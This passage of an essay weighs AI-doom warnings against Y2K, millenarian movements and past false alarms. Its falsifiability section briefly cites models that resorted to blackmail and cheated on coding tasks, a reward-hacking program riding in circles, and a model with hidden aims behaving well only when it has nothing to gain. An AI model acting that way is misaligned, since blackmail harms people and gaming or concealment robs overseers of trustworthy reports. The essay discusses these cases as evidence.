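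Nobody has tried relinquishing AI on the scale Joy had in mind. The leading companies did not stop training larger models after the 2023 open letter. Some people who worry about AI now ask for less than Joy did. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a research group, accepts that people can't prevent superintelligence, but wants to delay it until 2040 to give the world time to prepare. More's doubts about China and Russia would apply to that plan too, but rivals would have to cooperate for 14 years rather than forever.

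## Y2K: false alarm or averted disaster

Many people dreaded 1 January 2000 because computer programs all over the world had a fault, known as Y2K or the millennium bug, that would make them misread the year. Programmers spent years repairing it, and very little went wrong on the day, three months before *Wired* published Joy's warning. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there was never going to be one.

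### The fault

Computer memory was very expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers saved space by storing only the last two digits of each year. They expected somebody to replace their programs long before 2000, as the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem explained in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999). But many of their programs were still running in the 1990s, and programmers had kept using two-digit years in newer ones.

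A program that stored 1999 as 99 would store 2000 as 00 and take it to mean 1900. Suppose a bank pays 5% interest on $1,000 deposited on 1 January 1999. A year later the account should hold $1,050. But the program subtracts 99 from 0, concludes that the money has been there for −99 years, and calculates

$1,000 × 1.05⁻⁹⁹ ≈ $8

Other programs would drop the minus sign or stop. One customer who returned a video late got a bill for a century of late fees, according to PBS's *Y2K*.

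The repair was easy in principle, since programmers only had to put 19 or 20 in front of every two-digit year, but dates could be buried almost anywhere in a program, as The New York Review of Books (1999) pointed out. A quicker method, called windowing, kept the two digits and used a cut-off to determine the century. With a cut-off of 50, a program reads 49 as 2049 and 50 as 1950. But if that program sends a mortgage's end year of 40 to a program with a cut-off of 30, the second program reads it as 1940 instead of 2040.

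The world also had roughly 50 billion microchips built into medical devices, factory controls and other equipment. Nobody knew how many had the fault, and owners often couldn't repair a chip without replacing the equipment around it.

### Engineers and survivalists

Most engineers warned that unrepaired programs would stop or give wrong answers. Other people forecast "the end of the world as we know it", and a significant minority stored bottled water and canned food. Some officials were unsure which group to believe. According to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999), Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said in June 1998 that he didn't know whether Y2K would be a bump in the road or cause a worldwide recession.

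The official forecasts became calmer as the date approached. Baptist Press' *Y2K ‘very real,’ more effort needed to avert disruptions* (1999) reported that by early 1999 Bennett's committee thought talk of the death of civilisation was greatly exaggerated but the problem was "very real". From September 1999 the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with United Nations backing and World Bank money, predicted few serious disruptions, if any. These official forecasts, unlike those of the survivalists, roughly matched what happened.

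The engineers were badly wrong about the chips, though. In late 1998 and early 1999 they projected that 2% to 3% would fail. After testing in the last quarter of 1999, they lowered this to 0.001%, according to the Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). For 50 billion chips, that is a drop from at least a billion projected failures to about half a million. Testing showed that this part of the warning was mostly a false alarm.

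### What it cost and what broke

The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and businesses spent about $100 billion on Y2K, or roughly $360 per person. Worldwide estimates are less reliable. The market research firm IDC put the total at $320 billion, and a *Newsweek* journalist at $500 billion. Some of this money bought new computers and software that companies would soon have needed anyway.

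The Senate committee collected reports of hundreds of failures, though it couldn't verify each one or be sure that Y2K had caused it. A Pentagon satellite intelligence system failed shortly after midnight Greenwich time. About $50 million in Medicare payments arrived a day late, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. A bone-scanning machine in Japan got its patients' ages wrong. A court in Bari, Italy, accidentally erased its records for 1999. Seven American nuclear plants had minor glitches, none in safety systems. Y2K repairs caused some of the failures, including one that filled the government listings in Milwaukee's telephone directory with errors.

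Staff fixed most of these problems quickly, and the committee found no serious disruption anywhere.

### Elephant repellent and rat catchers

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, thinks the programmers took credit for preventing something that wasn't going to happen. In a 2018 essay for *The Globe and Mail*, he compares them to a man who sells elephant repellent and cites the absence of elephants as proof that it works. The economist W. Brian Arthur told a joke with the opposite point. In *The last word on Y2K* (2000), a town hires rat catchers before the year 1000, and when no rats appear, the town's leaders complain that they wasted their money.

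Some Y2K failures happened before 2000. Before the end of 1999, more than 70% of companies surveyed said they had already experienced one. In March 1998 a member of the Extropian list described a European distributor whose stock system had misread expiry dates and marked goods for destruction, losing the company several million dollars. These failures show that the fault was real, but they don't show how much of the repair work was necessary.

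The Australian economist John Quiggin had been sceptical about Y2K since 1998. Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, accepts that the work prevented some relatively minor problems but argues that most of the money was wasted. He would have preferred "fix on failure", or repairing programs only after they broke, for everything except a few critical systems.

Whether to check a system in advance or wait depends on what a failure would cost. Suppose a shop would pay $5,000 to check an accounting program that has a 20% chance of failing and causing $3,000 of losses. The expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × $3,000, or $600, so the shop should wait. Now suppose a power company would pay $1 million to check a control system that has a 1% chance of failing and causing $500 million of damage. The expected loss from waiting is $5 million, so the company should check.

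Quiggin's best evidence is that countries and businesses that prepared late, or hardly at all, also avoided disaster. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and that November a British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Much of eastern Europe almost ignored the problem, and many small businesses everywhere did little to prepare.

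This is strong evidence against the forecasts of collapse, but it doesn't show that the repairs were useless. Italy repaired some critical systems, so it is a better example of Quiggin's cheap strategy than of doing nothing. Pinker goes too far when he writes that unprepared countries and small businesses "had no problems". Italian courts had several failures, and the Senate committee listed malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses in France.

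Quiggin also argues that people should have known by mid-1999 that the danger was small. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in 1999, so their programs already had to handle the new date. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of failures in 1999 and 65% from 2000 onwards. Given that split, and because nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, Quiggin thinks the best forecast for 2000 was no critical failures, even without further repairs.

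The calculation is slightly oversimplified. If failures are independent and the expected number of critical failures in 1999 is one, there is still a 37% chance of seeing none that year, and about two should be expected later. Many of the programs that handled the new financial year well had also been repaired beforehand. But the quiet year was good evidence against hundreds of critical failures, and governments could reasonably have cut back on less important work.

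Quiggin thinks incentives discouraged managers from waiting to make repairs. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for saving money and a lot of blame if something broke. Recommending that everything be repaired was safer, because the manager could credit the repairs if nothing broke. Lawsuits strengthened these incentives, especially in the United States, and Quiggin thinks this helps explain why English-speaking countries spent so much.

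### The case for the repairs

Defenders of the spending reply that the late starters benefited from other people's work. In 1996, repairing business software cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected the price to rise above $4 as programmers became scarce. Instead it fell to a few cents, because companies developed tools that automated much of the work.

Late starters also knew which systems to check. Once engineers had found one model of lift or power-station control safe, other owners of that model didn't need to test it again. The International Y2K Cooperation Center says that the serious risks turned out to be confined to a few situations. Multinational companies repaired their own systems abroad and pressed their host countries to prepare. Some organisations turned their clocks back, which postponed the fault without removing it, and others switched to manual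 operation or kept extra staff on duty.

Quiggin doubts that countries could "piggyback" in this way if somebody had to check every device individually. Shared test results seem to answer that objection. His next question, why Australia didn't wait and piggyback too, is harder to answer. Perhaps it should have, but if every country had waited, nobody would have developed the tools or done the first tests.

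The center also tried to show that countries had spent in proportion to their dependence on computers. But even after it adjusted for the number of automated systems, its spending index ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. Later starts and cheaper tools probably explain some of the gap, but they don't prove that Sweden needed to spend 159 times as much as Bulgaria.

Defenders add that organisations hid their failures. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had reported some there. Someone who worked on financial software told Scientific American's *The Glitch That Didn't Steal New Year's* that the supposed non-event didn't match what he saw on his monitors. He said companies would almost never admit to failures for fear of lawyers, but that none of the failures had yet been a "show stopper".

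A survey of 1,750 people by the publisher CMP Media gave both sides evidence. *The Y2K Computer Bug* (Best, 2000) reports that a quarter of organisations had Y2K problems, and that more than half of those had a brief interruption of service. Quiggin cites what appears to be the same survey for its finding that 63% thought Y2K was mostly hype. These findings can both be true. A bank can hide an error in its accounts, but everyone would notice a week-long national power cut, so unreported failures show that the fault was common, but not that it was catastrophic.

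The evidence therefore shows that the fault was real, that it caused some failures even after the repairs, and that the forecasts of collapse were wrong, even for countries that had done little. It doesn't show how much money was wasted, because nobody compared similar organisations that had and hadn't made repairs. Chris Barton reported in *The New Zealand Herald* that IDC estimated the overspending at $70 billion. That is about 22% of IDC's figure for worldwide Y2K spending, far less than Quiggin's "most".

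### Y2K on the Extropian list

Members of the Extropian mailing list disagreed about Y2K as much as everyone else. In March 1998 one expected many of the world's economies to take their "worst beatings in history". In February 1999 a member called Mark predicted riots, bank runs and a stock market crash, and wrote that Russia and Japan were doomed. He later calculated that there would be only about $800 in cash for each person, so anyone with more than that in the bank had a reason to withdraw it before others did. Mike Lorrey replied that panic would do more economic damage than anything else, but planned to cash every other pay cheque instead of depositing it.

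Max More was much more confident. He answered Mark that "the Y2K doomsayers are going to look silly a year from now", at least about the United States, and offered to bet against civil war and mass unemployment. He was right about the United States. He also agreed, wrongly, that Asia and South America faced much more serious trouble, although he wondered whether their computers were old enough to have the fault.

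More based his view on the details of Y2K. The government systems that paid benefits were among the furthest along with repairs, and the Federal Reserve could supply banks with extra cash. He called his opponents doomsayers, but he didn't use the mistakes of earlier doomsayers as evidence against them.

On the afternoon of 31 December 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) told the list in *This magic millennium* that "the cloud of doom will be lifted" once midnight had passed safely.

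In October 2001 Steve Nichols, a list member, compared the Singularity debate to Y2K, but said that believers in the Singularity could keep moving the date. Harvey Newstrom, a security consultant on the Extropy Institute's board, objected that Y2K had been a real disaster, "predicted, corrected, mitigated and hidden after the fact", and said he had found many of the failures himself. "Disaster" seems too strong, but Newstrom was defending the warning. Nichols was talking about the Singularity in general rather than AI doom.

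### The comparison with AI

The comparison between Y2K and AI doom comes from outside the Extropian movement. In his 2018 essay, Pinker calls the possibility that AI will annihilate us a "21st-century version of the Y2K bug". The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* also lists the population bomb, Y2K and grey goo together as scares, along with Pandora and Frankenstein.

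Pinker grants that Y2K doesn't prove that every warning is a false alarm, and he has separate reasons for rejecting AI doom. One is that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would not be foolish enough to give it control without testing it. Y2K is an awkward example for him because clever programmers wrote the faulty software, and banks, hospitals and governments relied on it for decades before most of them checked what it would do in 2000.

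Quiggin doesn't use Y2K to dismiss other warnings. In *An echo of Y2K* (2009), he calls Y2K "largely spurious" but climate change "all too real", and complains that governments spent billions on Y2K without a serious scientific study. The columnist Peggy Noonan also compares AI to Y2K but reaches the opposite conclusion from Pinker, as her title, *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It’s Real*, suggests.

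Y2K, however large a danger, was unusually easy to deal with. Programmers knew exactly what the fault was and could set a computer's clock forward to see the effects. They also knew how to repair it, although the work was slow and dull. In *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K* (2026), a blogger named Bryan points out that there is no comparable patch for AI. Everyone also knew the date of the Y2K problem, so managers could decide which systems to repair first, and no company could put the work off beyond 31 December 1999.

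## The charge that AI doom is millenarian

Some Christians took the Y2K bug as a sign of the End Times, when Christ would return to judge the world. Some critics think AI doom is a secular belief of the same sort. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) reports that Marc Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" for their followers' violence after an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Scholars of religion use a more precise word, millenarian, and broadly agree on what millenarian beliefs have in common.

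### What makes a belief millenarian

The word "millenarian" comes from the Latin for a thousand years, the length of Christ's reign on earth in the Book of Revelation. Scholars now use it much more widely, for instance to describe Chinese peasants who rebelled in the name of a coming Buddha. Many see the same pattern in communism and Nazism.

Talmon's *Millenarism* (1968) defines millenarism as the hope of a salvation that is total, imminent, ultimate, this-worldly and collective. Believers expect life on earth to become perfect soon and stay that way, and the faithful to enjoy it together, usually after a catastrophe. They divide humanity into those who follow the message and those who don't, and they often set a date. When the date passes, the movement may break up or postpone the end to a more distant future.

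The historian Norman Cohn added that salvation comes by a miracle. *New Religious Movements*, an encyclopedia article, replaces the miracle with "superhuman agencies", because some recent groups expected help from extraterrestrials who obey the laws of nature. A superintelligence would be superhuman by definition, so the newer wording fits AI better than Cohn's.

James Hughes applied these ideas to his own side in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He was then a director of the World Transhumanist Association, as Cannon (2008) notes in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*. Hughes wanted people thinking about catastrophes to watch for four biases. Utopians are too sure that things will go well, and apocalyptics that they will go badly. Fatalists think nothing anyone does will matter, while messianists think one person, group or project has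 a unique role in saving the world.

Hughes didn't conclude that a warning must be false if the person giving it shows one of these tendencies. He thought fear was entirely reasonable during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He also thought apocalyptic fear could be useful, and gave the Y2K repairs as an example. His list gives people a reason to check their reasoning, but it can't establish whether that reasoning is sound.

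### A worry among transhumanists

Transhumanists worried about millenarian thinking long before the current dispute. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), More said that people are easily drawn to beliefs that promise salvation. He thought the Singularity was especially likely to attract this kind of belief if people imagined it as a single moment that other people's work would inevitably bring about. He called those who just waited for it "Passive Singularitarians". He knew of people who hoped to live for centuries but apparently didn't exercise or eat well, because they expected medicine to cure ageing in time.

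More criticised even Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of the Singularity, for describing it in a way that came close to encouraging belief in "a Future Rapture". In the Christian Rapture, God carries the faithful away to safety.

More expected a fast but gradual "surge" instead, which people would have to work for and might fail to achieve. When Kurzweil asked for a date, More said he couldn't give a precise one, but put the surge no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100. His best guess was around the middle of the century, when he would be in his eighties or nineties. Hughes cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly's observation that most such predictions fall within the predictor's own expected lifetime, as More's best guess just about does.

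Kurzweil shared More's dislike of passivity, but he suggested that the longing for salvation might not be irrational. He thought people might have this longing because they are anticipating the Singularity, and that religions might have hijacked it. He also argued that two world wars and the Great Depression had hardly affected the trends behind the Singularity. Hughes later described this confidence that technology will advance whatever people do as typical of millennialists. More was less fatalistic, since he thought a biological war or a hostile culture could prevent the Singularity.

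The computer scientist Nick Szabo, some of whose friends had joined the movement, later called the Singularity "basically a religious idea". He also gave two technical reasons for doubting it, and neither depends on whether the idea is religious. He argued that growth that looks exponential eventually levels off, and that specialised machines would beat a general intelligence in the marketplace. The first point is right, but we can't infer from it how capable AI will be when growth levels off. The second looks wrong now that people use the same general-purpose model to write code, translate and answer legal questions.

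### How well AI doom fits

Yudkowsky's main warning about AI doom is conditional, starting with "if", although AI doom often sounds imminent, as in his remark about a child reaching kindergarten. The warning most resembles what CenSAMM's scholarly dictionary entry *Millenarianism* (2021) calls avertive apocalypticism, in which people can prevent the catastrophe by responding properly. In the Bible, for example, Jonah warns Nineveh that it will be destroyed, the people repent, and God spares them.

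In the late 1980s the religious leader Elizabeth Clare Prophet taught that people could avert a nuclear war by reciting "decrees" that called on spiritual masters for protection. The decrees could work only if the masters existed. Yudkowsky's proposed cap on computing power would make larger models harder to train even if he is wrong about what those models would do.

AI doom is total, at least in the version where everyone dies, but it lacks the salvation that is central to Talmon's definition. People who believe Yudkowsky expect to die with everybody else, rather than be saved as believers in the Rapture hope to be. Talmon did find movements that expected a catastrophe without redemption, but Hughes thought there had been few. In his view, the idea of an end with nothing after it became truly popular only in secular times, and people have kept adding new threats since the arrival of nuclear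 weapons. Nuclear war is an awkward precedent for critics, because it shows that a fear of total destruction can be a response to a real danger.

Yudkowsky hopes for something like salvation if people avoid the disaster. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Émile Torres, a critic of transhumanism, quotes him as saying that if enough people survived a war fought to stop AI, there would still be a chance of "reaching the stars someday". This hope makes his view more millenarian than the forecast of disaster alone, which anyone could accept without wanting to go to the stars.

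The mark of a chosen few fits rather well. In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted a small institute to build the machine that would rescue humanity, which is close to Hughes's description of the messianic bias. Yudkowsky's present plan is quite different, because it needs governments to agree and covers every large training run. Hughes recommended this kind of approach. He thought dysfunctional millennialists neglected politics or turned to violence, and he preferred rules for a whole field of technology to attacks on particular people or companies.

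Yudkowsky wants states to be willing to bomb data centres to enforce a ban. Critics could cite this in reply, but state enforcement is very different from private violence. Religion News Service reports that AI safety advocates overwhelmingly denounced the attack on Altman, and that Yudkowsky insisted "only law can prevent extinction".

Moving the date is the best-known mark of millenarianism, partly because of *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a study of a small group around Dorothy Martin. In 1954 Martin predicted a great flood and promised her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. According to the book, when neither came, the group believed more firmly than ever and began to recruit. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, finds that Martin instead recanted, the group dissolved, and its efforts to win converts ceased.

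Forecasters of every kind also revise their dates, and they should when they learn something new. A revision should be judged by the reason for it. Yudkowsky's early dates count against his judgement, but besides postponing them, he came to expect ruin instead of salvation because he found a mistake in his own argument.

### Can anyone prove the forecast wrong?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the prophecy in Yudkowsky and Soares's book can't be tested because it fits whatever happens. They founded the AI company Mechanize and begin by saying that critics accuse their work of endangering the world, so they have an interest in the answer, but their argument still deserves a reply.

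They want a theory that makes predictions about today's models as well as future ones, and don't expect anyone to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that training gives AI alien aims that only mostly coincide with being helpful. In an online appendix they offer six kinds of evidence, including a model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these failings are rare and recognisably human.

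They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to friendly behaviour because developers trained the models to seem friendly. They point out that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but that nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

Some arithmetic shows what each side has right. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has dangerous hidden aims. If it does, it will give a friendly answer 95% of the time, and if it doesn't, 99% of the time. After one friendly answer, the chance of hidden aims is

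(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.49

So the friendly answer is very weak evidence of safety. Even a million friendly answers wouldn't be overwhelming evidence, because they aren't independent tests. A model that behaves well whenever it has nothing to gain from misbehaving could pass all of them.

By the same reasoning, the bad behaviour supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view only if we would expect less of it were that view wrong. If models pick up human failings from human writing, some blackmail and cheating would be likely whether or not the view is right. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of the essay adds that researchers knew about machines exploiting badly designed rewards long before Yudkowsky wrote about AI safety. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving towards a target but not penalised for moving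 away, so it rode in circles.

Barnett and colleagues call the book's method "more theology than science". They mean that Yudkowsky and Soares reason at length about ideal and immensely powerful beings that nobody has observed, explain themselves in parables, and present a choice between successful alignment and extinction. *Beware of non evidence based argumentation*, a post from within effective altruism, also criticises the book for relying on stories. The criticism is fair to the book's style, but one can state its argument without parables and then dispute the premises.

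The essay calls the theory unfalsifiable, but it also argues that experience counts against it, because developers have made each generation of models easier to control. These charges seem to conflict, since a theory that experience can count against is at least partly testable. Barnett and colleagues could reply that Yudkowsky and Soares refuse to accept the results, or were always too vague for anyone to hold them to a prediction. Those would be good reasons to trust the two men less, but they wouldn't stop other people from testing the theory.

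Several readers defended arguments from logic. One wrote that if somebody can already describe how a machine might deceive its trainers, it is reasonable to worry about future machines clever enough to do it. Another thought the dispute about alien aims was a distraction, since a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish aims would be dangerous too. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a separate response to the essay, accepts that the arguments for doom are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support, but adds, "This does not mean they’re wrong."

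Building a superintelligence with current methods and surviving would prove Yudkowsky and Soares wrong, but that is the experiment they want to prevent. People who are confident that a superintelligence would be safe cannot test their claim in advance either, so both sides have to argue from evidence about weaker machines.

Two of the forum's readers tried to settle part of the matter with a bet. An ordinary bet on extinction doesn't work, because someone who bets on extinction and wins can't collect. One of the readers, who found the case for misalignment plausible, therefore suggested taking $1,000 at once and paying back $2,000 in 2035, plus investment growth. Ignoring the risk of default, this is a good deal for the borrower if the chance that the debt still matters to them in 2035 is less than one half. But the borrower pointed out that money might stop mattering either because everyone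 was dead or because AI had made everything abundant. The bet would therefore mostly test whether AI transforms the world by 2035, and Kurzweil could reasonably take the same side as Yudkowsky.

### Whether the likeness matters

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) divides millenarian stories into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to human survival, a saving intervention and a utopia. Thelot finds all six in talk about AI and concludes that the similarities make warnings about AI less important for policy and more interesting as an expression of ancient anxieties.

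AI doom fits the millenarian pattern more loosely than it seems to, because the stages come from different people. Most of the utopia comes from Kurzweil and most of the threat from Yudkowsky. Thelot's example of a secular saving intervention is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, they would announce an imminent catastrophe that few people were qualified to confirm, and they would revise the date as their measurements improved. It would be foolish for a government to dismiss their warning just because it resembled a prophecy.

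A contributor to the discussion of *The AI Messiah*, another post on the forum, argues that people shouldn't give up a belief just because others who were wrong believed something superficially similar. By that standard, they say, you would have to accept a one-in-three chance that you are asleep now. The contributor admits that effective altruists, like religious fundamentalists, are willing to take strange ideas seriously, and that an unusual number of senior effective altruists used to be fundamentalists or hold other strange beliefs. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully.

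Many people who warn about AI also sound nothing like prophets, who usually present the end of the world as certain. Ben Garfinkel's estimate of the risk was a single-digit percentage. Yudkowsky is far more certain, but even he says he would change his mind if somebody knew how to build a superintelligence safely on the first attempt. Anyone can make up a probability, so giving one doesn't make a forecast good, but it does allow for the forecaster being wrong.

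People can also worry about AI without belonging to a movement. Most of the people who signed the 2023 pause letter had probably never belonged to any group that Andreessen would call a cult. CenSAMM notes that people have used millenarian language before to discredit political opponents on the left and the right as fanatics.

### The same charge against the Extropians

Scholars applied the label to transhumanist hopes well before most people had heard of AI doom. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises what Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, calls "Apocalyptic AI", which he found in the work of Kurzweil and Hans Moravec. Both separate mind from body, and are unhappy that biological minds learn slowly and die. They look forward to a new world of computation, which people will enter by copying their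 minds into machines. Geraci argues that they borrowed this structure from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world.

CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, another entry in the dictionary that CenSAMM contributed to, covers both the hope that technology will bring a golden age and the fear that it will destroy humanity. It includes cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, and the pursuit of immortality.

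Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group Extropianism with transhumanism, effective altruism and four other sets of ideas. Torres argues that atheists who missed the hope and purpose of religion invented a new one, with eternal life, cryonics for resurrection, and a superintelligence in place of God. Torres thinks people who expect doom and people who want to build AI as fast as possible share this worldview and disagree mainly about how likely building AI is to backfire.

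The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026) points out that Torres grew up among evangelicals who expected the apocalypse, and uses the phrase "secular religion" to arouse suspicion. Torres may therefore recognise millenarian thinking better than most people, or see it too readily.

In 2002 More told Kurzweil that as a teenager he had lost his belief in psychic phenomena and religion, and that with "those paths to any form of transcendence closed" he had turned to science and technology. This gives Torres some support. But unlike Talmon's believers, More expected people to keep changing without ever reaching a final, perfect state, and he thought they would have to do the work themselves.

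Those are good distinctions, but people who expect AI doom can also point out that their forecast promises nobody salvation and that governments could prevent the disaster. If the Extropians' differences from religion count in their favour, so do these. It is even harder for Andreessen to apply the label to others, because for a while his Twitter profile described him as a "TESCREAList", Torres's name for a believer in the whole bundle.

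More has said that people enjoy imagining the apocalypse. They also like to think that they won't die. A transhumanist can use the label "millenarian" fairly by applying it to both the fear and the hope, as Hughes did when he examined Kurzweil's hopes alongside Bill Joy's fears.

This matters for More's case against delaying AI. Suppose a ten-year delay would lower the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but that, as in the earlier estimate, 5% of the people now alive would die because a cure for ageing came later. A reader who distrusts forecasts that sound religious might halve the first figure, so that the delay would cause as many deaths as it prevented. But the promise of escaping death sounds at least as religious as the threat of extinction. If the reader halves the second figure too, the delay still prevents twice as many deaths as it causes.

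## How much a record of failed scares can show

Max More, Ronald Bailey and Steven Pinker each support their doubts about AI with a list of predicted disasters that never happened. Overpopulation, grey goo and Y2K were each more complicated than they appear on such lists. But even if every case on a list were a simple false alarm, its value as evidence about the next warning would depend on how the cases were selected.

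### Choosing the cases afterwards

Anyone who looks only for failed warnings will find only failures, however often warnings come true. Suppose scientists and campaigners issued 100 serious warnings about technology in the past century, and 60 were right. A critic could still list 20 of the 40 that were wrong, and the reader would see only failures, just as if all 100 had been wrong.

Critics may leave accurate warnings out of a list of scares without meaning to, because people stop thinking of a warning as a scare once it proves right. British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain didn't finish banning the material until 1999. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by breathing in asbestos, accounts for hundreds of thousands of deaths, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. In the 1920s doctors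 warned against adding lead to petrol, after workers who made the additive had hallucinations and died, but the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars didn't stop until 2021. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of such cases, has a chapter on leaded petrol.

A warning can look as if it failed because people acted on it. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer is slowly recovering. Scientists now broadly agree that CFCs destroy ozone, as Mazur notes in *True Warnings and False Alarms*. The disaster was averted, but a 1994 book on environmental fears treated the warning as a false alarm.

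The ozone layer was one of 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner examined in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the Agency's 2013 report. The editors of an earlier volume had asked industry representatives for cases in which governments took precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. The editors suggested looking at Y2K later, but it isn't among the 88.

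Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups. They then checked each case against scientific reviews, starting with those from international bodies such as the World Health Organization. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had regulated the supposed danger and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the danger wasn't there.

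Only four cases qualified as false alarms. Another 28 were real dangers, and in 32 the evidence was still unsettled. In 11 cases no government had imposed any regulation. In seven the critics had considered only part of the danger, and in six the precaution might have created a new danger. For example, American officials considered banning nitrites in bacon because they can form substances that cause cancer, but nitrites also prevent botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning.

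Only four of the 88 cases count as false alarms, partly because the definition excludes the 11 unregulated cases. These include the claims that coffee causes pancreatic cancer and that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. The vaccine scare was a false alarm in the ordinary sense and frightened many parents. If all 11 were false, there would be 15 false alarms against 28 real dangers. Showing that something is harmless is also much harder than leaving the question open, which helps explain the 32 unsettled cases.

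Cox's *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) criticized an earlier version of the study, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), for calling risks "real" without proof of harm. In one case, Cox wrote, the study assumed that children swallowed contaminated soil and treated that assumption as evidence that the feared danger from dioxin was real. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

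The study can't be used to estimate how often warnings are right, because it started from warnings that somebody had already called false. It is some evidence that people who compile such lists mistake real dangers for false alarms. Even if Cox's criticism ruled out half the real dangers, 14 of the 88 alleged false alarms, or about one in six, would still have been true.

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a less lopsided sample. He took 31 public controversies about technology between 1948 and 1971. An earlier researcher had picked them because they were controversial, rather than because the warnings were wrong. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more often than those from government officials or campaigners.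 The amount of hype made no difference to whether a warning was true. Warnings about AI come from both kinds of source, so Mazur's test doesn't settle much here. He also thought that such odds were a poor guide to a particular case.

All of these warnings were about ordinary hazards, though. The doctors who worried about lead in petrol didn't forecast the end of humanity. A critic of AI doom could reasonably count only forecasts that everybody would die, and all of those whose dates have passed were wrong.

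### The extinctions nobody could record

No list of past forecasts can include a correct forecast of human extinction. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that people systematically underestimate how often such disasters happen because they can only look back on a past that humanity survived. Sandberg and Bostrom had been on the Extropian mailing list.

Imagine 100 planets with people on them. Over a long period, each planet has a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption, and each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone there. On average, 50 planets have no eruption, 45 have one that kills everyone, and five have one that leaves survivors. People are left to study the rocks on 55 planets, and they find traces of an eruption on only five, or one in eleven. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high. If eruptions always killed everyone, the people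 still alive would never find traces of one. Ćirković and his co-authors concluded that, for disasters like that, people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion. He points out that survivors are rare on dangerous planets, so your survival is evidence that your planet isn't dangerous.

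Suppose there are 10,000 dangerous planets like those above and 10,000 quiet ones, where the chance of an eruption in each period is one in eleven. After eleven periods, people survive on about 14 of the dangerous planets and about 3,900 of the quiet ones. Of these, about five dangerous planets and about 385 quiet ones have had exactly one eruption. So someone who finds traces of one eruption in eleven periods can be nearly 99% confident of living on a quiet planet, where the true chance of an eruption matches the frequency they observed.

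Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from a safe distance. The Martian could have seen everyone on Earth die, but no Earthling could have lived to report it. If the Martian and an Earthling have the same information about past eruptions, though, they should reach the same conclusion about the danger, because it should depend on the evidence they have rather than on whether they could have had different evidence. Thomas seems to be right, although the argument depends on some disputed assumptions about how to reason when you might have been somebody else.

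Critics of AI doom may be able to answer the objection that failed forecasts of extinction prove little because nobody would have survived to record a correct one. Suppose that forecasters of extinction were right half the time. Humanity's chance of surviving 20 independent forecasts would then be 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Our survival is therefore very good evidence that those forecasters were unreliable.

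We can infer much less from our survival about a danger that didn't exist at the time. Thomas discusses an estimate of the risk from natural disasters, based on the roughly 200,000 years our species has existed. If nature had a one in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, the chance of lasting this long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is probably much lower. But no AI that could overpower everyone existed during those years.

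### Which cases AI resembles

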